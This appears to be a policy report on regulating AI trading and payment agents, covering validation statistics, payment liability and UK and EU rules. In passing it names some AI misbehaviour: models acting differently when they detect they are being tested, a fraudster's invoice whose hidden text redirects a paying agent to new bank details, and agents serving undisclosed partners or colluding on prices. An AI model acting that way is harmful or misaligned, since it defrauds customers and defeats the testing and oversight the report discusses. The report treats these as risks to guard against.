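*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing the whole deployment of an AI agent, not just a language model such as GPT-6 Sol. The deployment includes the model's version, the software around it, the tools, the login permissions, the place where it runs and the person accountable for it. The same language model can be harmless when it answers questions and dangerous when it can place orders. The firm's instructions matter as well, and so do the tools, because a faulty price feed can mislead a good model. Mike Hsu, the lead author, used to run the OCC as acting comptroller.

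That is the best answer, but it doesn't settle how to treat the customer's standing instruction. If that instruction is part of the model, a bank with 150,000 customers has 150,000 models, and no bank could validate them all. It is more practical to treat the instruction as an input and test the agent on a large sample of real customer instructions. The sample would have to include vague, contradictory and reckless ones, since SR 11-7 called for tests with extreme inputs.

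Conceptual soundness is also hard to check. Someone validating a default model can see that income is in the formula and ask why. Nobody can read a language model with billions of parameters that way, and the bank probably doesn't know what data the supplier trained it on. In SR 26-2, however, the agencies accept that measures of interpretability, or comparisons with other models, may be more practical than studying a model's theory. A bank could compare the agent's choices with those of a simple index portfolio and ask for an explanation of the large differences. This would reveal odd behaviour but not its cause.

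Outcomes analysis needs a correct answer to compare with the output. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, but when a customer asks for promising little-known companies there is no list of right answers. Returns are a poor substitute because luck dominates them for so long. Suppose an agent really does beat the market by an average of two percentage points a year, and its results typically vary by 20 points around that average. The time needed to tell this from luck with reasonable confidence is roughly

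years = (2 × yearly variation ÷ average advantage)² = (2 × 20 ÷ 2)² = 400

An agent that trails the market by five percentage points a year would be easier to detect, but detection would still take about 64 years. Adding accounts helps only if their agents make different bets.

A bank would do better to test for things that have a clear answer, such as whether the agent stayed within the customer's limits, whether it bought the company it meant to buy rather than one with a similar name, and whether the report it relied on exists. An agent could pass all of these tests and still pick poor shares, so this kind of validation can show that the agent is under control but not that its advice is good. The bank also has to repeat each test, because the agent's choices vary from run to run.

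Supplier updates make ongoing monitoring much harder. A bank decides when to change its own default model and tests the new version first. With a hosted model, the supplier decides when to change it, and even a routine refresh can change results, as it did in Han's loan experiment. A bank can try to fix the version by contract, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. The bank could then run the new version alongside the old one, without letting it trade, and compare their orders. Tests on the old version would be weak evidence about the new one, so the bank would have to repeat most of them. An agent that searches the web can also behave differently without any update if its sources change.

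Effective challenge would also be harder. Few people are competent to question both a portfolio and a language model. Those who are can persuade the bank to restrict the agent or not launch it, but they can't make Anthropic retrain Claude.

### What a clean test record shows

A bank that tests its agent 3,000 times without a failure might feel ready to launch it. The statistics are less reassuring. If the agent fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

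(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. Robinhood had about 70,000 agent accounts in July. If the agent in each account took one action a day, up to 70 failures a day would be consistent with the test results.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate (70,000 actions) |
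|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 70 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7 |
| 210,000 | 0.0014% | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be much lower or even zero. If the agent fails once in 3,000 tests, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, or 111 failures a day.

If an agent fails on only 0.1% of its actions and takes one action a day for a customer, the chance of at least one failure over 250 trading days is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. Failures can range from buying $5 too much of an index fund to selling everything in the account, so a bank should calculate separate bounds for minor and serious failures.

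The tests must also be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails. The bank has then effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is nearly 10%. The tests must resemble real use as well. Testing an agent only in calm markets shows little about how it will behave in a crash, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

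Failures may not be independent across customers either. A fake news story could mislead thousands of agents within the same hour. A year's worth of failures, about 25,000 at seventy a day, could happen in one afternoon, which would be far harder for a bank to handle than the same number spread over the year.

Fixed limits outside the agent are often a cheaper way to reduce harm than more testing. If a separate program blocked 95 of every 100 bad orders, the worst case after 3,000 clean tests would fall from 70 bad orders a day to three or four. The program would also be much easier to validate than the agent, though it would miss the same kinds of bad choices as the market access controls.

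A bank can run more tests when software can mark the results. Software can check whether an order exceeded a limit at almost no cost. If a person had to spend five minutes judging whether each trade was reasonable, marking 210,000 tests would take 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. The bank would have to repeat much of that work after each significant update.

### Measuring the reliability of financial agents

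No study from 2026 seems to report how often a trading or banking agent fails over thousands of realistic tasks. The experiments on loyalty come closest. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials per combination in their flight-booking test, enough to detect a large preference for the sponsor but far too few to show that a model is safe. A model that never recommended the sponsored flight in 100 trials could still recommend it about 3% of the time.

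Hsu and colleagues want to standardise how firms report such tests. Their draft contains no failure rates, but it sets out what a firm would have to specify before a failure rate meant anything. The scope of a deployment D is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is how much the agent does without a person, on a scale from T0 to T4. O is the setting in which it may operate, A⁺ the kinds of action it may take, A⁻ the kinds it may not, and C the controls that contain it. For example, an agent in a bank's app might trade without approval (T), but only in American shares, during market hours and in accounts under $5,000 (O). It might be allowed to buy and sell (A⁺) but not to trade options, borrow or make transfers (A⁻), and its controls might be a limit on each order and an off switch (C).

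The firm then claims that the agent works reliably within that scope, and each part of that claim can prove false. The part about human approval fails if the logs show people approving everything out of habit, and the part about controls fails if the off switch is described in the paperwork but missing from the running software. Failing a single critical safety test would block the whole profile, however good the average performance, and a new model version or tool could cancel the profile.

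There would be three levels of evidence. At the lowest, the firm would compile what it already knows about the agent. At the next, it would test the agent in its own systems, and at the highest, an independent assessor would run the same tests. SR 11-7 similarly called for validation by people who had not built the model, but here the assessor could come from outside the firm.

At the top level of autonomy, T4, the agent acts without approval, software blocks any action outside its scope, and the system falls back to a tested safe state when it can't continue. That suits card-fraud screening, where the system can decline a payment. The safe state is harder to define for a trading agent that stops halfway through a rebalance.

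The proposal also covers platforms with thousands of customised agents. The company that runs the platform would guarantee limits that apply to all of them, for example that no agent can trade options or read another customer's data, instead of testing each agent. One counterexample would disprove the guarantee and cancel the profile of every agent on the platform. Hsu and colleagues say the guarantee covers only containment and doesn't show that any agent's work is good.

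The design is promising and more specific than anything the regulators have published. But it is a draft without results, and three of its six authors work at MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks and would presumably gain from a new standard. Firms could also pick easy scenarios if they were allowed to choose their own.

### The case for the exclusion and the gap it left

The agencies say they left out agents because the technology is changing too fast. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that no fixed framework could keep up. It adds that SR 11-7 was meant to prevent the use of bad models, while SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models at all. A bank that spends a year documenting a fraud-detection agent before using it leaves its customers exposed to fraud in the meantime. If agents had been included,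 examiners might also have applied the old steps mechanically, asking for the theory behind a language model or a yearly review of software that changes every month.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, also conclude that the old process doesn't suit agents. They argue that it assumes stable models and data, relies too heavily on a single validation at the start, and checks performance too rarely afterwards. They propose putting monitoring software beside each model and having regulators run their own agents to look for dangerous patterns across firms. Their criticism fits how many banks worked better than it fits SR 11-7, which called for ongoing monitoring. They also describe these systems as learning continuously, but the language model in most products stays fixed between updates, even if the agent's stored memory grows.

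The critics mostly accept that the old framework fitted badly. The opinion piece on unanswered questions supports removing it but objects to the lack of a replacement. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, and each bank has to work out its own answers. Hsu and colleagues think the exclusion has made it harder for regulators to compare firms. They warn that if an agent causes serious harm before a common framework exists, regulators may respond with crude rules that also block useful products.

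Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried. He argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools to make sure the systems operate safely even without new rules. However, examiners may have less power to use those tools than before. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The agencies excluded agentic AI, but state attorneys general have asked Congress to go in the opposite direction (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

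The agencies were right that much of model validation doesn't fit agents, especially outcomes analysis that relies on a correct number. But several parts of the old process still work while the technology is changing. A bank can list its agents, write down what each may do, set limits on it, and give someone outside the project the power to stop a launch. The technology's novelty makes these steps more important, and in SR 26-2 the agencies themselves treat complexity as increasing a model's risk. They could have kept these four steps for agents and postponed the rest until they knew more.

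The OCC's November framework addresses most of these issues, which suggests that six and a half months was enough time to write useful guidance. But it guides only OCC examiners, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't appear to have published an equivalent.

Brokers, the firms that have released trading agents to the public, have no equivalent either. FINRA could change this without a new rule. Rule 3110 already requires a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed", and FINRA could state that a broker running its own agent doesn't meet this requirement unless someone independent has tested the agent and can stop its release.

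## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment

A customer who loses money on an agent's trades can usually get it back only by showing that a firm broke a duty. Under payment law, by contrast, the bank or card issuer generally has to refund most or all of a payment the customer did not authorise, even if it did nothing wrong. The customer usually bears the loss if they authorised the payment. This distinction is easy to apply when a thief uses someone's card, but harder when a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes and it buys hiking boots, because the customer agreed to let the agent pay but not to that purchase.

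### American rules for bank accounts and debit cards

Regulation E, which the CFPB writes under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. If someone steals a card or other means of access, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- **Up to $50** if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft.
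- **Up to $500** if they take longer, but report it within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows an unauthorised payment.
- **No limit** on later payments that a report within those 60 days would have prevented.

Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives the example of a thief who spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. A customer who learns of the theft on Monday and reports it on Friday loses $500. Reporting it by Wednesday would have cut the loss to $50. Under the CFPB's commentary, the bank can't make customers bear more of the loss for being careless, even if they wrote a PIN on the card.

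Customers lose this protection if they give someone else the means to pay. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* covers the case where a customer lets a relative or co-worker make payments and that person exceeds their authority. The customer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make payments. The rule defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access", which is broad enough to include the login token a customer gives an agent.

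It is unclear whether the exception for a "person" to whom the customer gave access applies to AI agents, because an agent is not a legal person. The customer may bear the loss either way. A payment is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it, and a bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool, like a web browser, so the customer initiated the payment. The bank could also argue that the exception applies because the AI company is the person to whom the customer gave access.

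*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, warns that customers may therefore have to pay for their agents' mistakes. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), Lande raises the opposite concern, that agents could greatly increase what banks owe. Both could happen, because the bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, so a large rise in disputes would be expensive for banks even if the law favoured them on many of the payments.

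### American rules for credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. The limit does not cover charges by someone with "actual, implied or apparent authority" (*Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB*, 1995). Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own behaviour made it reasonable to believe that the other person was allowed to use the card. Whether it exists depends mostly on state law. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, the cardholder is liable when a relative or co-worker they allowed to use the card exceeds the authority given.

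Credit cards are still safer than debit cards for agent purchases. If a shop sells faulty goods and won't fix the problem, the cardholder can raise the claim against the card issuer, up to the amount still owing on the purchase. A cardholder also owes nothing when someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card.

The card networks go further than the law by promising customers zero liability for unauthorised payments on debit and credit cards. But Quick and colleagues point out that these promises also generally exclude payments by anyone the customer authorised to use the card. When a bank refunds an online purchase, the networks' rules usually pass the loss to the shop's bank, which passes it to the shop, so shops have a reason to block agents.

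### British and European rules

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The payer can consent in advance and need not approve each payment. The bank must promptly refund an unauthorised payment, though it can make the customer bear up to £35 of the loss if a thief used a stolen card or credentials. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount. The regulations have no equivalent of the American exception for people to whom the customer gave access, but a bank could argue that pasting a password into a chatbot was grossly negligent.

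Britain and the EU also require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of the following: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). An agent cannot provide a fingerprint. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes a workaround in which the customer passes the checks once and the agent then carries a token that proves this, valid for a limited time and purpose. No current rule expressly provides for this workaround. The British government plans to start removing the detailed authentication requirements, according to the FCA and PSR's *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*.

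Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer. The scheme protects consumers, charities and very small businesses, but doesn't cover card payments. The victim's bank pays up to £85,000 and recovers half from the bank that received the money.

The EU's current rules resemble Britain's because both come from a 2015 directive. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on a replacement in November 2025, but it does not apply to payments yet. Under the new rules, payment firms would have to refund customers who were tricked by someone posing as their bank. Companies that provide technical support for payments without holding the money would be liable for up to the value of each payment if they failed to support strong authentication. These could include a company that supplies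 an agent or the wallet it pays from, depending on how regulators interpret the definition of technical support.

### Four ways a payment can go wrong

| What happens | Who probably pays in the United States | Who probably pays in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the wrong item within its limit | The customer | The customer, who can often cancel the order |
| The agent exceeds its limit | The customer, unless the card issuer had promised to enforce the limit | Unsettled |
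| A fraudster's web page misleads the agent | The customer for a bank transfer; usually the shop's side for a credit card | Unsettled for a bank transfer; usually the shop's side for a credit card |
| A thief steals the agent's credentials | The bank or the shop, apart from at most $50 if the customer reports it quickly | The bank or the shop, apart from at most £35 |

The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of a customer who asks an agent for five apples and gets five pounds, or about 20 apples. The shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, so the customer has no claim against the shop to raise with a card issuer. In Britain, customers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so they could return the wrong hiking boots, but the right does not cover perishable food. The customer could try to recover the cost from the AI company, but its terms will probably disclaim responsibility,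 and few people would go to arbitration over such a small sum. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for what an agent buys with a Robinhood card. American Banker asked Visa and the issuing bank how they would handle disputes when an agent misreads what the customer wants, and neither replied.

Suppose a customer sets a limit of $150 and the agent spends $400. If the customer set the limit on the card itself, the issuer should decline the payment. If it doesn't, it has broken its promise, and the customer has a good argument for a refund. If the customer only mentioned the limit in a prompt, the issuer didn't know about it. The American commentary on lent cards suggests that the customer then owes the full $400, including the $250 over the limit.

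The result could be different if the agent is the bank's own. The customer did not give the bank access to the account, because the bank already had it. Under the same CFPB commentary, customers owe nothing for mistaken transfers by a bank's employees. Software isn't an employee, but a bank would struggle to justify moving the loss to the customer because it replaced an employee with an agent.

In Britain, the customer could argue that they consented only to payments of up to the sterling equivalent of $150. The bank would reply that it received a valid token. But the bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough. No court or regulator seems to have decided how far consent to an agent extends.

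Fraudsters copied the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand that had gone into administration, and ChatGPT included some of the fake sites in its answers to shoppers, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from the security think tank RUSI. An agent with a card could have gone on to pay for shoes on one of those sites.

Under American law, the result would depend on how the fraudster took the money. If the agent sent a bank transfer, the bank would treat it as initiated by the customer or someone they had authorised, and the customer would probably bear the loss. If the agent entered a debit card number and the fraudster later used it for a different purchase, that purchase would probably count as unauthorised, because Regulation E protects customers when someone obtains their means of access through fraud. This assumes that deceiving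 the agent counts as deceiving the customer. If the agent paid by credit card and no shoes arrived, the customer could dispute the charge even if it was authorised.

To illustrate the problem in Britain, RUSI describes a small business that lets an agent pay invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised because the business had authorised its agent to pay invoices. The reimbursement scheme applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", but here the fraudster deceived only the software. The business could therefore have no protection under either the rules on unauthorised payments or the reimbursement scheme.

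If the scheme applied to a £900 invoice, the business would get back at least £800, since a bank may deduct up to £100. A business whose owner was fooled by the invoice would qualify, so it would be odd to refuse a business because its agent read the invoice instead. The regulator could settle the point by saying that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

**Stolen credentials.** Theft is the easiest case because the thief never had the customer's permission. Giving the same token to an agent doesn't change who bears the loss, unless a British bank can show that the customer was grossly negligent. Proving that there was a thief is difficult because the agent and the thief might use the same token, and both might pay from a rented server far from the customer's home. As with a disputed trade, the AI company has the logs that could settle the question, and the bank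 may have no right to see them.

### Cards and contracts designed for agents

Payment companies have started to deal with these problems through their own schemes. In the schemes Freshfields describes, a card network replaces the customer's card number with a token that works only for one agent or purpose. The customer can limit how much the agent spends and where. Some platforms admit only registered agents, while others use a wallet that the customer fills in advance, so the agent can't spend more than the wallet holds.

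Mastercard's system for agent payments is called Agent Pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a digital signature that lets a shop tell an approved agent from an ordinary bot. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a mandate, signed by the customer, that sets out what the agent may buy. If the mandate specifies running shoes under $150 and the agent buys hiking boots, everyone can see that the agent made a mistake, but the mandate does not by itself determine who pays for the boots.

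Dedicated virtual cards and prepaid wallets protect customers from large losses better than refund rules do. If a thief steals a virtual card with a $200 monthly limit, the customer's whole account isn't exposed. But the limit doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong shoes or a fraudulent shop from charging $199.

Freshfields also suggests that banks agree with AI developers on how to share losses. This is straightforward when the bank itself offers the agent, but when a customer connects an outside agent, the bank and the developer may have no contract. The Consumer Bankers Association therefore suggests private rules that would bind everyone in the chain, including developers, as card networks' rules already bind banks and shops.

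Agents that pay in stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, could bypass these protections. Quick and colleagues explain that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not define the "funds" it covers, so it is unsettled whether Regulation E applies to these payments. An agent told to find the lowest total price might choose stablecoins to avoid card fees without accounting for the customer's loss of the right to a refund.

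### What regulators said in 2026

The CFPB does not appear to have said anything about how Regulations E and Z apply to agents. According to the payments company Chargeflow, no law in force in the United States, Britain or the EU as of November was written for purchases by agents. The card industry is fairly comfortable with this. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) quotes the head of a payments trade body telling Congress that many existing principles, including authorisation and liability, apply. But the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, asked House Democrats in August to reject any safe harbours from consumer law for companies that use AI.

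British authorities have said more. In March the FCA promised to consider whether agent payments need new rules, which Payment Expert (2026) called the FCA's most concrete commitment on the technology so far. In a consultation on payment law from 14 July to 6 October, the Treasury asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for agents (Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*). In October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, their delegated authority and who is accountable for them (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

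The FCA published its expectations for firms and technology providers on 24 November. It is most concerned about agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed, and wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). On 2 December, RUSI wrote that it was still unclear who pays when a fraudster deceives an agent.

### Should payment firms bear the losses?

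The main argument for making payment firms bear the losses is that they can prevent more of them than customers can. A bank can cap an agent's spending, delay its first payment to a new recipient and notice when thousands of agents start paying the same account. A customer can do little except write a careful prompt. Banks can also spread the cost. Suppose one agent payment in 2,000 goes wrong and loses $200. That averages 10 cents per payment, which a bank could recover through fees, while the affected customer would otherwise lose the full $200.

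Payment providers can also benefit from bearing losses. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. The card networks later voluntarily added zero-liability promises to encourage people to use cards.

The usual objection to refunds is that customers who expect one will be careless. They might set high limits and give vague instructions, and some would blame the agent for purchases they simply regretted. The bank usually can't see the customer's prompt, so it would find these claims hard to reject. People who never use agents would pay part of the cost through higher fees and prices.

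Britain's reimbursement scheme provides some evidence on whether customers become careless when banks cover their losses. Customers made 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, before reimbursement was compulsory. Banks that had to pay for fraud also had more reason to stop it, so better controls could have hidden some extra carelessness. But any increase in carelessness was too small to outweigh whatever was reducing claims.

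The evidence is less relevant to mistaken purchases. Hardly anyone wants to be defrauded, even with a refund, because fraud is unpleasant and the refund may not come. A customer who can keep an item and get the money back has a much stronger incentive to complain. Payment firms are also poorly placed to prevent mistaken purchases, since they can enforce a $150 limit but can't judge which shoes someone wanted.

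It would therefore make sense for payment firms to bear losses from theft, from fraudsters who deceive agents, and from spending above a limit the firm offered to enforce. Customers would bear the cost of unwanted purchases within the limit, but would keep any right they have to return them. If an agent ignored a clear instruction, the AI company should contribute to the loss. A bank or card network could make it contribute much more easily than a customer with $400 at stake could.

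## The rules in Britain, the European Union and Singapore

British rules focus on how customers fare and which manager was in charge, whereas an American broker owes a customer most of its duties only once it has recommended something or taken discretion over the account. In the European Union, a firm that picks investments for a client must check that they suit the client, even if software picks them. Singapore has described what a firm's systems should check before an agent's order goes out, but it has not made those checks compulsory.

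### Britain's Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA also sets out four outcomes in more detail, and each has a fairly direct meaning for a broker that offers a trading agent:

- **Products and services.** The firm decides which customers a product is for and checks that those are the people using it. An agent built for day traders should not end up managing money that someone lives on.
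- **Price and value.** What the customer pays must be reasonable for what they get. An agent that trades constantly could fail this test through dealing costs alone.
- **Consumer understanding.** Customers need information they can use to make a decision. A firm might test whether they realise that a notification arrives after the trade.
- **Consumer support.** Switching an agent off should be no harder than switching it on.

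Firms have to gather evidence on these outcomes, and their boards must review it at least once a year. For example, a broker with 150,000 agent accounts would need to know whether older customers were losing more than others, and act if they were.

The Consumer Duty holds a firm to what a prudent firm could reasonably have done, and doesn't guarantee that customers won't lose money. Customers can't sue for a breach, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and can order the firm to pay compensation.

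Evidence of good outcomes is harder to produce when an agent acts alone. In *The Mills Review*, a study for the FCA's board, Mills (2026) warned that an agent might make thousands of tiny decisions, that one-off consent might not be enough for them, and that a customer could be harmed before noticing.

### Customers who connect their own agents

The Duty probably applies, at least in part, to a British broker whose customer connects ChatGPT, because it does not depend on a recommendation. The broker still offers the connection, takes the orders and runs the account as part of a regulated service. It would have to consider what harm that service could foreseeably cause and which customers should have access to it. If its own data showed retired customers losing heavily through connected agents month after month, saying that it does not supervise the agents would be a weaker answer than it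 is for an American broker.

The Duty would not make the broker responsible for every share ChatGPT picks. It binds OpenAI only if OpenAI carries on a regulated activity in Britain. Four British regulators wrote in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that the Duty already applies to financial firms "using agentic AI", which leaves open how the Duty applies to a firm when its customers use the AI.

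Carolan, a lawyer at Reed Smith, expects the Duty to make connected agents more complicated for British brokers than for American ones. He asks whether supporting a particular AI tool implies that the broker approves of it, and so how thoroughly the broker should test it. He also sees a conflict of interest for brokers that charge per trade. He describes a "know your agent" check as a starting point, modelled on the identity checks firms already run on customers. The firm asks whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how the customer documented that authority, what records exist and who is liable. A broker could answer the first four questions with a well-designed connection, but the last depends on unsettled law.

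### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

Under the senior managers regime, a firm must name an individual who answers for each important area of its business. The regulator approves that person, and a Statement of Responsibilities records what they are in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they took those steps, but dropped the idea in 2016.

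An AI agent can't fill the role because, as Mills notes, it is not a legal person in Britain either. The argument for holding a person responsible is that a firm trying to outgrow its competitors may accept fines as a cost of growth, while a manager whose career is at risk is less likely to do so.

The most useful precedent for agents involves ordinary software. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its main supplier properly, including checking that the supplier was ready. A manager whose firm rents a model from Anthropic would be in a similar position after an update, and would still have to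 ask what had changed and test the model even if they couldn't read its code.

Suppose a firm's agent starts buying shares beyond the limits its clients have set. A manager would have a strong defence if they had the agent tested on realistic instructions, received an alert on the first day and switched it off. They would not have a strong defence if they had read three reports of the same fault and left the agent running, even if they understood little about language models. The case is more difficult when a manager did everything sensible before a failure that nobody predicted. That manager has probably taken reasonable steps, so the firm could be liable while no individual is.

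Mills thinks the regime works well when people make the decisions but comes under pressure when they only monitor them. Firms told the Review they wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, but none asked for a different system. In November, the FCA reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

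Banks have more specific rules for their models. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets five principles: identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them soundly, validate them independently, and limit the damage when they fall short. It requires banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Its definition of a model includes methods whose output isn't a number, so a trading agent could well qualify. The American guidance, SR 26-2, excludes agents. But SS1/23 is mainly for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it doesn't bind an online broker.

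### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published his Review on 6 July 2026 after receiving 140 written submissions. It sorts uses of AI into five levels by the role left to the human. The person is an operator who uses AI as a tool at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant who gives guidance at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. A Robinhood customer who turns off trade approvals moves from level 4 to level 5.

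The Review then judged where each part of British regulation starts to struggle:

| Part of the framework | Works well up to | Under pressure from |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers regime | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| Consumer Duty | Level 3 | Level 5 |
| Boundary between advice and guidance | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Which activities need a licence | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Rules on surviving outages and supplier failures | Already strained at level 1 | Level 4 |

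Mills concludes that the framework is sound and needs adapting rather than replacing. He is not a neutral judge of the Consumer Duty, which he says he was proud to help build. His table gives more cause for concern than his conclusion does, because agents that trade without approval are already on sale in the United States and would pose problems for every item in it.

The Review's consumer research suggests that some Britons would use such products. FCA figures from a survey of more than 5,000 people show that 20% said they would be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals set in advance. About 26% trust general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and many don't realise that the usual routes to compensation won't apply.

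Mills made seven recommendations. The most urgent was to study, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose AI for money matters and whether more of these uses should need a licence. The deadline is early January 2027, and no findings seem to have appeared yet. He also wanted the FCA to clarify how the Duty and the senior managers regime apply to more autonomous systems, expand its AI testing lab, coordinate more closely with other regulators, and support a public-interest AI service to help people manage money.

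Mills's recommendation on agents is the most practical for brokers. Britain has no register of agent operators and no standard way for a customer to give an agent limited authority that a firm can check. The Model Context Protocol, which connects many agents to brokers, lacks strong guarantees of identity and clear mandates. Mills expects that, without rules on liability, a sensible firm will insist on its own human confirmation at every step. He prefers to build standards for agents into Open Finance, the FCA's project for sharing customers' financial data, but admits that agents could spread before this is done.

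The last recommendation is that the FCA itself use agents to sort firms' submissions and look for patterns across the market. People would still approve decisions, so the FCA's AI would stop at level 4. Mills recommends this because, if many firms rely on one model, an update could harm customers at all of them while each firm saw only faint signs of the harm.

The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and endorsed relying on broad principles, but FCA statements on the day did not commit the board to any single recommendation. The regulator followed in October with examples of good and poor practice, drawn from its supervision and its testing lab (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). Its November expectations for agents are also aimed at social media platforms (FCA, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, 2026).

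UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argued that regulators should not add rules or guidance prematurely and should concentrate on points of genuine uncertainty. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. The two positions are compatible, and liability for connected agents is one of the clearest points of genuine uncertainty in the field.

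### What four British regulators said together

A shopping or investing agent can fall under several British regulators at once. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the authorities for competition, data protection and communications. Its March 2026 paper on agents is a discussion document, not policy, but all four members agreed that existing law applies to agents and that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility".

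The DRCF also identified some problems that a financial regulator might miss. An agent may serve undisclosed business partners of the company that deployed it. Several agents may learn to coordinate prices without being told to, and each can look harmless when examined alone. The paper recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must check with a person. On 30 October the regulators followed the paper with a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026).

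### Licences and algorithmic trading

A business needs FCA authorisation to carry on certain listed activities, including advising on investments, arranging deals and managing someone's investments at its own discretion. As in America, customers who trade only their own savings need no licence, but a start-up whose agent picks and buys shares for paying customers probably needs one.

As in America, it is less clear how the rules apply to general-purpose AI companies. Albu reports that the FCA expects some agent products to need authorisation at launch and others to come under regulation later as they change. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) likewise says technology companies could come within the rules as their systems begin to arrange borrowing and make investment decisions. Licensed firms already complain that an unlicensed chatbot can tailor its suggestions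 to one person, while the "targeted support" they can offer is a suggestion designed for a group of similar customers.

Brokers also have reason to care whether the AI company needs a licence. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer can sometimes undo an agreement with a licensed firm if it resulted from the work of an unlicensed business that needed a licence. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a customer out of a pension contract on this ground. If a court decided that an AI company was giving unlicensed advice through a connected agent, a broker that accepted the resulting business could face the same argument. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, and judges can uphold an agreement where that would be fair.

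Britain and the EU also regulate algorithmic trading, under rules that come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The rules define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. An investment firm that trades this way must test its algorithms, set limits, be able to cancel all its orders at once and notify its regulator. These rules would very likely cover a firm that runs its own trading agent.

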